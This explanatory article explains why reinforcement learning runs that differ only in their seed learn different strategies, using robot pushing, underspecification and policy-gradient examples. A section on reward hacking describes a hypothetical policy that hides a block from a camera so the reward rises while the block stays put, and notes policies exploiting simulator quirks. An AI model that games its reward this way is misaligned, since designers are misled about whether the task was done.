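# Why reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random seed learn different strategies, and what that means for reliability

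## What does a random seed decide in a training run?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Roboticists use it to teach machines to walk, fly and handle objects. Much of this training happens in simulation, where practice costs little and no hardware breaks. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots at the same time.

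Training uses random numbers at many points. In most software, a single number, the random seed, starts the generators that produce them. A run is one complete training under one seed. Two runs with the same code, reward and settings but different seeds can produce robots that do the same job in visibly different ways.

### One task, from observation to policy

Farama Foundation's *Push* documents a simulated task that many researchers use, in which a robot arm has to slide a block across a table to a target position. The arm's two-fingered gripper stays shut throughout. The agent receives an observation 25 times per simulated second. Each observation consists of 25 numbers for the positions and velocities of the gripper and block, plus the coordinates of the block and the target. The agent responds with an action, a small movement of the gripper along three axes. The episode ends after 50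 steps, or two simulated seconds. The simulator then returns the gripper to its starting position and draws new random positions for the block and the target.

The reward depends only on the distance between block and target. In the default version the agent gets −1 for every step on which the block is 5 cm or more from the target, and 0 for every step on which it is closer. (A second version gives the negative of the distance itself, so that small improvements count too.) Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the return. A robot that brings the block into range after 20 steps and keeps it there collects a return of −20. One that never gets there collects −50. Researchers usually weight later rewards a little less, by a discount factor γ just below 1, and what training tries to maximise is the average over many episodes:

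$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and π is the policy, the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. In modern work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and learning means changing its weights, the many thousands or millions of numbers that determine its output.

Training begins with random weights, so at first the arm moves aimlessly. The learning program runs this policy for a batch of episodes, adding some randomness to the actions so that the arm tries movements it would otherwise never make. Sometimes the gripper happens to knock the block the right way. The program then adjusts the weights to make actions that preceded a better return than usual more likely. It repeats this process with the slightly changed policy, often for many millions of steps.

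*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the agent in this loop generates its own training data, and that the quality of the data depends on what the agent learned before. A robot that has begun to push with its fingertips will mostly gather experience of pushing with its fingertips. This dependence matters a great deal for seeds, and most other machine learning lacks it. A program that learns to label photographs, for example, works through the same collection whatever it has learned so far.

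### What the training seed sets

A computer generates "random" numbers with a fixed arithmetic procedure. The seed is the number that starts the procedure, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. The training seed therefore determines the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions, the starting positions in the simulator, and the order in which the program feeds recorded experience back to the network in small batches. Simulators can also randomize the objects themselves. *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation*, from the documentation of another robot simulator, ManiSkill, lists their shapes and textures among the randomized properties. When a run uses several copies of the environment, ManiSkill gives the first copy the seed itself and derives a further seed from it for each of the others.

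Patterson and colleagues divide the seed's effects into nature and nurture. Two agents can differ by nature because they start from different weights, and by nurture because they encounter different experience during training. They compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and the agent produced by each run to an individual rat.

Ordinary experiments cannot measure how much each source of randomness contributes, because changing the seed changes all of them at once. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the sources by giving each its own generator with its own seed. They trained agents with deep Q-learning, a method in which a network estimates the return to expect from each possible action. The agents played the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of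 bricks. In each group of five runs, they let one source vary and held the others fixed. The table gives the standard deviation of the final scores as a percentage of their mean.

| What varied between the five runs | Counterpart in the pushing task | Spread of final scores, Nagarajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same run five times | 0% |
| Initial network weights | How the untrained arm moves | 43.6% |
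| Chance events in the game | Where block and target start | 37.7% |
| Exploratory actions | Which movements the arm tries out | 16.9% |
| Order of training batches | Which recorded steps each update uses | 6.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | The last digits of each calculation | 12.4% |

The ranking is less certain than the figures suggest. Five runs is a small sample, and the difference between the effects of initial weights and exploratory actions was not statistically significant. The runs with chance events played a harder version of the game, which sometimes repeats the player's last move, and their average score was far lower, so their percentage is hard to compare with the others. Scoring the best network from each run instead of the last one raises the figure for batch order from 6.7% to 21.5%, though one exceptional network accounts for much of the increase. Still, any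 one of these sources was enough to make the runs diverge.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the mechanism a cascading effect. A small early difference changes what the policy does, which changes the data it learns from, which changes the next policy. In every group of runs where something varied, the scores started close together and spread out as training went on.

### What can vary under a fixed seed

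The runs in the last row of the table diverged even though every seed was the same. Graphics processors carry out thousands of additions in parallel and do not always finish them in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the final digits of a sum. In Breakout, the five agents still had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps. Then the rounding differences grew large enough to change an action, and that change cascaded into different experiences.

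PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a note for users of a neural-network library widely used today, also warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across versions of the library or types of machine. One feature it describes times several ways of doing the same calculation and keeps the fastest. Because timings vary, the program may choose differently from one run to the next, even on the same computer. Users can turn such features off and force a fixed order of operations, but this usually makes the program slower.

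Robot simulators can also make training runs hard to repeat. According to *Reproducibility and Determinism*, part of the documentation for the robot-training framework Isaac Lab, simulations of rigid bodies and jointed machines repeat exactly on the same hardware and software version, but the physics engine doesn't guarantee this for cloth and soft objects. Even with rigid objects, changing their surface properties during the simulation can change the order of operations on the graphics processor, and the resulting differences in the last digits may grow over thousands of simulated frames. Language-model training has a similar problem. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide to the language-model training library verl, warns that two runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves by default, partly because of how the system schedules and batches requests.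 The library has a special mode to prevent this.

On a physical robot, no setting can make training runs exactly repeatable. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) lists sensor delays among the sources of randomness there, and a seed doesn't control those delays.

A seed specifies a run only when the hardware and software are also fixed, so it makes little sense to call a seed good in general. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran one fully deterministic program on two computers with different graphics processors and library versions, each computer produced exactly the same result every time, but the results differed between the two computers.

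### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Testing a finished policy also takes random numbers, for example to place the block and the target. The seed for these test episodes is called the evaluation seed, and it plays no part in training the policy. It is good practice to keep it separate from the training seed. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, used environment seed 0 for training and shifted the seed by 1,000 for validation, so that the two sets of environments did not start from the same random numbers. Nagarajan and colleagues tested their Breakout agents from 100 preset starting situations, with exploration turned off, so that any difference in score had to come from the networks.

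A table of scores can easily mix up two kinds of variation. A single policy does better in some episodes than in others, since some blocks start in awkward places. Separate training runs also produce separate policies, which may differ however many episodes one averages over. Testing one policy over a thousand episodes measures that policy precisely but doesn't show what the next seed would have produced. This limit applies to the original main results in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, each of which comes from one training seed. The paper describes them as single observed trajectories of training.

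Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured both kinds of variation. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. In one case, all ten agents had much the same wide range of scores, so testing each agent only a few times would have shown differences between seeds that weren't real. In Space Invaders, the pooled scores of all the agents formed two clusters. With one of the algorithms on Q\*bert, the scores of individual agents formed two clusters. The same policy tended to do either well or badly, and seldom got its average score.

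Real robots show the same two layers, though each episode takes much more effort to run. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained policies for a cheap robot arm to pick up a ball. The policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement, so less depended on the seed, but it still changed the outcome. With 100 demonstrations, one seed gave a policy that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Another gave a policy that scored 0 of 10, and 0 of 10 again when the researchers retested it, so bad luck in the test is an unlikely explanation. Both policies usually missed with their first grasp. The better one recovered and reached the ball in 7 of its 10 episodes, while the other did so in 2 of 20. The researchers found no seed that was consistently better across different amounts of training data.

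Ten attempts with one policy and twenty with the other are weak evidence. How many runs a fair comparison needs is a separate statistical question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) split ten runs that differed only in their seed into two groups of five, and the groups had clearly different average learning curves.

### The gripper, and strategy as distinct from score

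A policy's strategy is separate from how well it performs. In robot manipulation, the strategy depends largely on which part of the robot touches the object.

The usual tool is a parallel gripper, whose two fingers slide towards each other in a straight line. Franka Robotics' *Franka Hand Product Manual* (2025) describes a typical one. The fingers have exchangeable tips, and the designer expects the inner surfaces of these tips, the finger pads, to hold the object. Each finger also has an outer face, which points away from the other finger. The fingers project from a housing that contains the motor, and the side of the housing between and around the fingers is the palm. A flange behind the housing joins the hand to the wrist, the last joints of the arm. The Franka Hand measures 205 by 127 by 63 mm, and the manufacturer designed it for fingers 54 mm long. Much of the hand's surface is therefore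 outside the fingers, and any part of that surface can push a block.

In the pushing task the fingers are closed, so the pads press against each other and the block touches the fingertips, an outer face or the housing. Neither the observation nor the reward includes which of these is touching the block. One policy may nudge the block along with its fingertips, and another may lower the hand and shove with the housing. If both need 20 steps, both have a return of −20, even though their strategies differ. A strategy here is the way a policy does the task, described by its contacts, its movements or the order of its steps.

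Designers deliberately leave the method out of the goal. Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify "what we want to achieve, not how we want to achieve ...". This lets the agent find solutions that its designers did not think of. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms on several assembly tasks with one general reward that prescribed no method. Although some training episodes began with the object already firmly in the gripper, the finished policy for putting a drawer into a cabinet did not grasp the drawer firmly. It flipped the drawer over repeatedly and then pushed it in.

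The robot's strategy might not matter while it stays in the conditions it trained in, but it starts to matter under distribution shift, which is any difference between training conditions and those of use, such as a heavier block or a more slippery table. The most common case in robotics is sim-to-real transfer, where a policy trained in simulation is used on a physical robot. Some shift is certain there, because real contact involves deformation and changes between sticking and slipping, which simulators replace with simpler models such as single contact points and springs. Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy's performance gap as the absolute difference between its expected return in simulation and in reality, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. Two policies with equal returns in simulation can have very different gaps, a possibility researchers call underspecification,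 and you can't tell from the simulated score alone which policy has the smaller gap.

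## How can a policy come to use the wrong part of a gripper?

The reward in the pushing task depends only on the block's position, so a push with the housing earns the same return as an equally fast push with the fingertips. Sometimes the part that the designer would call wrong earns a higher return. For example, a policy that needs 18 steps with the housing gets a return of −18, while one that needs 20 steps with the fingertips gets −20.

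The designer may have assumed that the robot would push with its fingers, but nothing in the program reflects that assumption. This can cause unintended contact, in which the object touches a part of the robot that the designer did not mean the policy to use.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target, using a similar reward that allowed several methods. The trained policy sometimes pressed down on one side of the puck, tipping it partly up, and then slid it to the target. At other times it moved the puck from the top or the sides, depending on the adjustment needed. It succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. They trained four policies with different seeds for each network design, but did not report whether the methods differed between seeds.

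A designer can write the required contact into the reward. In *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025), a robot hand earns reward for lifting an object only while its thumb and at least one other finger are touching it. Prescribing the whole movement, however, can slow learning. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) compared a reward based only on the object with one that also rewarded the robot for following a person's fingertip movements. The task was to pivot a plate, lift it and put it in a rack. With the extra term, the policy learned more slowly because it first focused on copying the hand, and its final performance was not substantially better.

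### A constructed example

The numbers in this constructed example come from geometry, not an experiment. A gripper points straight down and cannot tilt. Its closed fingers are 4 cm long and together 2 cm wide. Their tips skim the table, so the lower edge of the gripper's housing is 4 cm above the table. The housing is 20 cm wide and centred on the fingers, which are slightly in front of its front face. The block is a 6 cm cube, and the target is straight ahead of the block.

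One policy lines up the fingers with the middle of the block and pushes. Another approaches with the block 6 cm to one side, so the fingers pass beside the block and the front of the housing pushes against the block's top 2 cm. Both policies can bring the block to the target in the same number of steps.

Now suppose someone replaces the cube with a block that has the same base but is only 3 cm tall. The fingers still push it, but the housing passes 1 cm above it. Unless the second policy happens to move the gripper sideways, the gripper never touches the block, and the episode ends with a return of −50.

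| Height of block | What the fingers can push against | What the housing can push against |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | The lowest 4 cm | The top 2 cm |
| 4.2 cm | The lowest 4 cm | The top 2 mm |
| 3 cm | The whole side | Nothing: the gap is 1 cm |

With 4.2 cm cubes, the housing strategy still works, but only if the arm keeps its height accurately. If the arm is 3 mm too high, the housing misses the cube. A designer who trains and tests with 6 cm cubes won't see this problem, because both policies do equally well on them.

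### What makes one contact easier to find

An agent can learn to use a contact only after experiencing it, so it is more likely to learn the contacts that random movement produces most often. Suppose the untrained gripper in the example sweeps forward from random sideways positions. The fingers hit the block if its centre is within 4 cm of theirs, a band 8 cm wide. The housing hits it if its centre is between 4 and 13 cm away on either side, two bands totalling 18 cm. More than two thirds of the first contacts would therefore be with the housing.

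The housing may also make a block easier to steer. A broad, flat surface keeps the block straight, while narrow fingers turn it unless they push close to its centre. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in a task with a T-shaped object, which turns and moves differently depending on the side and angle of contact. The usual trajectories made contact in similar areas, while the rare ones that the paper's method uncovered went around the T and pushed from the other side or at its upper shoulder. Several contacts could produce the same displacement, but the policy ordinarily used only some of them.

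Finger length determines whether the housing can push the object. With 7 cm fingers, the housing in the example would clear the cube, so no strategy could use it. With 2 cm fingers, the housing could push against 1 cm of even the 3 cm block. How freely each part can move may also matter. In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a five-fingered robot hand learned to turn an object without human demonstrations. For precise grips, the policy tended to use the little finger, where people would typically use the index or middle finger. The paper's tentative explanation is that this hand's little finger can move in one more way than its index, middle and ring fingers.

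The starting pose influences which part of the gripper touches the block first. A gripper that begins each episode with its fingertips beside the block will mostly explore finger contact, and one that begins low and off to the side will mostly explore contact with the housing. The plate experiment in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap* suggests how much the starting pose can matter. The robot hand began in a pose taken from a human demonstration, just before the manipulation started, and the reward for the object was then enough to train it. However, the experiment compared reward and did not establish which surfaces of the hand touched the plate.

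Friction can rule out a contact by making the block fall over. The force needed to slide a block is the friction coefficient μ times its weight. If the gripper's lowest point of contact is at height $h$, this force tends to tip the block over its front edge, while the block's weight, acting halfway along its width $w$, holds it down. Leaving aside friction between gripper and block, a slow push slides the block without tipping it if

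$$\mu h < \frac{w}{2}$$

When the housing pushes the 6 cm cube, $h$ is 4 cm and $w$ is 6 cm, so the cube slides without toppling only if μ is below 0.75. On a rubbery surface with μ = 0.9, the housing would topple the cube, but the fingers would still slide it because they touch it all the way down to the table. Training on such a surface would therefore favor using the fingers.

All these contacts depend on shapes that exist only in the simulator. To save computation, simulators usually calculate contact using simple shapes, such as boxes, instead of the robot's detailed surface. A box that stands in for a rounded housing has flat faces and sharp edges, so it may push a block more reliably than the real housing would. Simplification can also remove obstacles. In OpenAI's experiments, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole on the physical hand that was missing from the simulated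 one.

Even with accurate shapes, a simulator can miscalculate contact. Bodies may sink into each other, which *DexRepNet++* (2026) penalizes in its grasping reward. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) noticed that MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, produced unrealistic contacts with its default settings. They cut the time step from 2 milliseconds to 1 and added calculations that suppress slipping, which made the contacts much more realistic.

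### Documented cases

There seems to be no published experiment in which policies trained in the same set-up use the fingers with some seeds and an unintended part of the gripper with others, so we can't say how often this happens. The closest cases each show part of this pattern.

The clearest evidence that seeds can change how a robot uses its body comes from a robot without a gripper. In *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot with wheels for feet to balance on two wheels and open doors with its front legs. The task reward was +1 at every step when the door's hinge was between about 86 and 120 degrees, and 0 otherwise. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states helped the agent find this reward. Other reward terms encouraged an upright stance and smooth movement, but none specified how the robot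 should hold the door.

Schwarke and colleagues found that changing only the seed changed the resulting policy significantly. The trained robots held the door open in a variety of poses. When the task was to move a package from a table to a bin, the differences were subtler, mainly in leg position and stepping pattern. Their explanation is that a reward for the result alone does not steer the agent towards any particular movement, so chance in exploration can lead to different solutions, especially in tasks with a lot of contact. The same freedom made learning less reliable. With the bonus at its lowest tested weight, six of ten seeds learned to push a door open, compared with all ten under a reward that guided the robot step by step, although that reward failed on the harder tasks. The paper shows the varied poses in pictures but gives no counts, so it is unclear how they were distributed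 over the seeds.

Yin and colleagues report that policies for two-fingered grippers behave differently across seeds. Some turn a peg by dropping it and grasping it again, but even these policies still use the fingers.

Zhou and Held's experiment bears most directly on which part of a gripper a policy uses. Their robot had to grasp a large, flat box in a bin. The box was too wide to grasp from above, and the bottom of the bin blocked the desired grasp from the side. The reward combined the gripper's distance from the desired grasp with a penalty for each marked point of that grasp that lay below the surface under the box. It did not specify which finger should touch the box or that the robot should use the bin's walls.

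The typical successful policy put the top finger against the side of the box and pushed the box against a wall until it tilted. Once the bottom finger was underneath, the policy let the box drop onto it and moved into the final grasp. During training, some policies instead tried to scoop up the box with the bottom finger, as many people would probably expect, but they usually got stuck. The bottom finger could lift the box, but a parallel gripper's finger cannot bend or roll to bring the box between the two fingers. In a third method, which worked, the robot flipped the box until it stood on its side and then reached for the grasp.

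Zhou and Held state that a single network may use either the dropping or the standing method, depending on the current state, so their paper does not support attributing the two methods to different seeds. Whether a run got stuck using the bottom finger could well depend on its seed, but they do not report that outcome separately for each seed. Their results do show that the surroundings matter. When they removed the walls, the success rate fell to 0% and the policies pushed the box off the table.

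Nguyen and Choe (2020), in *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, also observed several methods in one trained agent. A simulated arm had to pick up a tool and use it to drag an object to the bottom of an arena. With a straight stick, the agent made a wide sweep 71% of the time and batted the object 11% of the time. Most of the sweeps occurred when the object was in the upper part of the arena, and most of the hits when it was in the lower part. All five training runs converged, but Nguyen and Choe analysed behaviour by tool and position, not by run. Because one agent's method can vary with the object's position, a video of two robots using different methods is weak evidence of a seed effect unless both started in the same situation.

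In another case, the agent made unexpected use of the object rather than the gripper. In *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani (2019) put a wall or a ditch between a simulated arm and a target that was usually out of its reach. The agent had to get a box to the target and lost one point for every step the box was not there. The researchers expected it to learn to throw the box, but it first learned to punch the box down against the table so that it bounced over the obstacle. The agent observed positions and velocities but not the box's elasticity, so it could have learned about the elasticity only from the results of its actions.

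The arm later learned to grab and throw as well, and the same policy used both methods. In the experiment with the wall, it was more likely to punch when the target was further away. Vargas and colleagues did not compare seeds. They also worked only in simulation, so the springiness they attribute to the box's material might equally be a side effect of how the simulator calculates contact.

### Alternative solution or reward hacking?

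Reward hacking means collecting reward without achieving what the designer wanted. Pushing with the housing ordinarily doesn't qualify, because the block does reach the target. Reward hacking could occur in the pushing task if a camera estimates the block's position. The policy might learn to cover the block with the gripper in a way that makes the software place the block at the target, so the reward goes up while the block stays where it was.

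A method that reliably achieves the goal in the conditions where the robot will work is a valid alternative solution. One example is tilting a box against a wall with the top finger. Zhou and Held tested this on a physical robot with ten test cases, most outside the range of the training objects. A policy trained with varied sizes, densities and friction succeeded in 78% of attempts, while a policy trained in one fixed environment used similar methods but succeeded in only 33%. The same basic method can therefore be reliable or unreliable, depending on how well the policy carries it out.

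The housing strategy in the constructed example is physically sound and would work on a real table with a real 6 cm cube, but a modest change in the block makes it fail. Whether this fragility matters depends on the use. In a factory that handles only 6 cm cubes, the strategy might run for years without trouble.

Exploiting a simulator error is a different fault, because the method relies on physics that doesn't exist. If the simulated housing could sink into the block and drag it along, the policy would fail on a real robot even with the original cube. Peng and colleagues warn that learned policies are prone to exploiting a simulator's quirks in ways that don't work in reality. Watching the simulation may not be enough to tell this fault from fragility. The box-punching arm's punch, for example, could be a clever solution or an artefact, depending on how a real box behaves.

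An unexpected strategy is hard to distinguish from reward hacking when the designer wants something that the reward leaves out. In the package task, Schwarke and colleagues tried to prevent the robot from throwing the package by ending an episode whenever the package touched neither the table nor the front wheels, except near the bin. A thrown package that lands in the bin meets the stated goal, but if the designer also wanted gentle handling, the robot has earned full reward without doing the whole job. Some people would call that reward hacking. The disagreement is about what the designer wanted, so examining the policy cannot settle it. The same applies when a robot uses the gripper's housing to push a block to its target but scratches the gripper.

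### When unintended contact does harm

Which part of the gripper a policy uses matters in practice, partly because a worn fingertip on a gripper like the Franka Hand is easy to replace, while repeated scraping or knocks to the housing could damage a much more expensive part.

Force is harder to control at a place without sensors. If a gripper has touch sensors only in its fingertips, a push with the housing produces no touch signal, and a controller that relies on those sensors cannot detect that it is pressing too hard. A hand that comes down low enough to push with its housing may also hit the table or neighbouring objects. Zhou and Held reduced such risks by making the arm compliant, so that it gave way under load instead of smashing the gripper into the box or the bin. This also raised the success rate. *HANDFUL* (2026) instead penalises unwanted contact, including collisions between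 hand and table and touches by fingers that the robot needs to keep free for its next task.

Contact away from the fingertips can be useful when engineers plan for it. In *ETac* (2026), a simulated hand that grasps without vision earns extra reward when more of its parts touch the object, including the palm and finger segments. The larger contact area helps prevent slipping. *TWINS* (2026) extends the idea to the surface of the robot's body. A person wearing instrumented arms demonstrates a task, and a robot with matching joints and touch sensors learns to imitate it. The learned policies moved from one phase of a task to the next in response to contact with the body surface, rather than just replaying the demonstrations. They could do this because the robot had touch sensors where the contact occurred.

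## Why do identical settings lead to different strategies?

Training pushes a policy towards high return, but many different policies can have a high return. Let $J^*$ be the best return that any policy can reach on the training task, and let ε be a margin too small to care about. The near-optimal set contains every policy whose return is within that margin of the best:

$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : J(\pi) \ge J^* - \varepsilon\}$$

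In the pushing task, suppose the best return is −18 and ε is 2. The set then includes a policy that pushes with the gripper's fingertips and averages −19, and one that pushes with its housing and averages −20. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that when a task has several optimal policies, they typically visit different states or take different actions, so they are different strategies in the ordinary sense.

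The training objective favors high-reward policies over others but provides little or no basis for choosing among them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* for language models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then the total probability that the model gives to correct answers. It reaches its maximum of 1 whether the model always produces the same correct solution, spreads its answers evenly over all correct solutions, or does anything in between. In each case, the gradient, which the training program uses to update the weights, is zero.

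Which strategy a run learns depends partly on chance and partly on the learning algorithm's bias, its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others for reasons unrelated to reward. One such bias is exploration that happens to produce more contacts with the housing. Developers who want separate runs to behave alike have to make that an explicit goal. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes similarity between runs a second goal alongside return. Similarity can't be the only goal, because an algorithm that always produced the same useless policy would be perfectly consistent.

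### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on new test data from the training conditions. Those models may behave differently under other conditions, and the usual test doesn't show which ones will work well there.

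D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic model to show how different solutions can fit the same data. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But each infected person initially infects three others in the first case (β times D) and only 1.4 in the second, so the epidemics end very differently. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the values of β and D they got depended on the starting value of D. Two pairs of values that matched the early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

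They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a large neural network that is a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on corrupted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
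|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On ObjectNet it varied only twice as much, so underspecification matters much more for some shifts than for others. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones, so picking the network with the best ordinary score would not have reliably produced a robust one. On average, two networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs, even though their accuracy was nearly identical.

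A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, did better on every test but still varied. Its spread was only 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 points on images with changed contrast, more than double ResNet-50's.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure. In one structural failure they cite, a diagnostic network learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict the label in the training images, so any network with the best possible score would have used them, whatever its seed. In an underspecified problem, a sound solution would score as well as an unsound one, and training may return either. Training with several seeds helps tell the two faults apart, because a structural failure should appear in every run.

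Reinforcement learning gives small differences another way to grow, because the policy also shapes its own data.

### A two-strategy example

Suppose a policy has only two strategies, A and B, and each always pays 1. A single adjustable number z represents its preference for A, and the probability of choosing A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At z = 0 the policy chooses each strategy half the time. Training samples one strategy, observes the reward, and changes z by the step size times the reward times the slope of the logarithm of the sampled strategy's probability. This is the plain form of policy gradient. The slope is 1 − p for strategy A and −p for strategy B. With a step size of 1, the update is

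$$z \leftarrow \begin{cases} z + (1-p) & \text{after sampling A} \\ z - p & \text{after sampling B} \end{cases}$$

If the first sample is A, z rises to 0.5 and p to about 0.62. If it is B, z falls to −0.5 and p to about 0.38. The expected change in preference is zero, and not only at the start:

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)(-p) = 0$$

Individual runs move apart anyway, just as gamblers who bet on fair coin tosses end up with different amounts of money. After two steps, about 62% of runs have sampled the same strategy twice, and their probability of choosing A is about 0.71 or 0.29. In the other runs, that probability is about 0.47 or 0.53. The strategies are equally good, so no run has found a better one than any other.

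The runs slow down as they approach 0 or 1:

| Probability of A before the step | After sampling A | After sampling B | Chance of sampling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.785 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.9901 | 0.974 | 1% |

When the probability p of choosing A is 0.99, the policy samples A on almost every step, and each sample raises z by only 0.01. A rare sample of B lowers z by nearly 1, but the policy still chooses A more than 97% of the time. The variance of the change in z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the start and about 0.01 here. With unlimited training, a run would eventually move back past the middle, but real training is finite, so a policy that has drifted to one end will probably still be there when training stops.

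The example depends on every sample earning a positive reward, which makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it just did. Most practical algorithms first subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the expected return. With a baseline of 1, all the updates in this example would be zero and every run would stay at 0.50. With a baseline of 1.5, sampling A would lower its probability to about 0.44. A small baseline makes the agent tend to repeat its recent actions, which *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls committal behaviour. A large baseline makes it tend to try something else, which the paper calls non-committal behaviour. Two algorithms with the same average update can therefore differ greatly in how much their runs diverge.

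### How an early lead becomes lasting

A robot at the start of training mostly fails, and failures change the calculation. Add a third option to the example that pays 0, and give each option its own preference number. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the probabilities of the two working strategies and $J = p_A + p_B$ for the chance of success. On average, one step now changes the gap between the preferences for A and B by

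$$(p_A - p_B)(1 - J)$$

With $p_A = 0.3$ and $p_B = 0.2$, the gap between A and B widens by 0.05 per step on average, even though they are equally good. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change this average. Whichever strategy is ahead keeps extending its lead as long as the policy sometimes fails. This effect disappears once the policy stops failing, but by then one strategy already has a lead.

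Lochab and colleagues derive a similar effect for GRPO, a widely used method for training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. In their analysis, the expected advantage of the leading solution over another correct one grows with the gap between their probabilities. They checked this with a small artificial policy that had three correct outputs among a larger number of wrong ones. Even when all outputs started with equal probability, chance determined which correct output was sampled most, and training amplified that output's lead until it had nearly all the probability.

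A strategy that becomes rare enough may never be tried again. If its probability is 1% and the program samples eight attempts per update, the chance that at least one of them uses it is about 8%. Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible beyond this point. That seems slightly too strong, since the program can still sample a rare strategy, but it is close to true for a training run of ordinary length.

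*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) finds that GRPO's average update leaves the ratio between two correct solutions unchanged, rather than favouring the more probable one. It differs from Lochab and colleagues' analysis in how it models an update. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, two options with the same score grow at the same percentage rate. In Lochab and colleagues' model, the update acts on preference numbers, and the more probable option gets a larger share of it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar still expect diversity to disappear under GRPO, because random sampling moves the ratio and nothing moves it back. They compare this to an equation from population genetics, in which a gene variant with no advantage can take over a population by luck. Larger batches weaken this noise. For STaR, a method that retrains a model on its own successful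 answers, they find a winner-takes-all effect even without noise.

Practice can make a lead more lasting still. Suppose A and B both pay 1 at first, and each pays 0.1 more every time the policy uses it, up to a maximum of 2. This is a rough model of a robot that becomes more skilled at whatever it does most. The expected change in z in the original two-strategy example is now

$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

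where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the current payoffs. If the first sample is A, then p is 0.62, A pays 1.1 and B still pays 1. The expected change is about +0.02. Had the first sample been B, it would be −0.02. One accident has turned a balanced situation into one with a direction.

Now suppose the run has used A ten times and B twice, and chooses A with probability 0.9. A pays 2 and B pays 1.2, so the expected change is +0.07 per step. B would need eight more uses to catch up, but the policy chooses it only once in ten steps, and less often as p rises. The run will probably finish with A, and another run that happened to start with B will probably finish with B. Both end up with a payoff close to 2, so their scores don't show that chance led them to different strategies.

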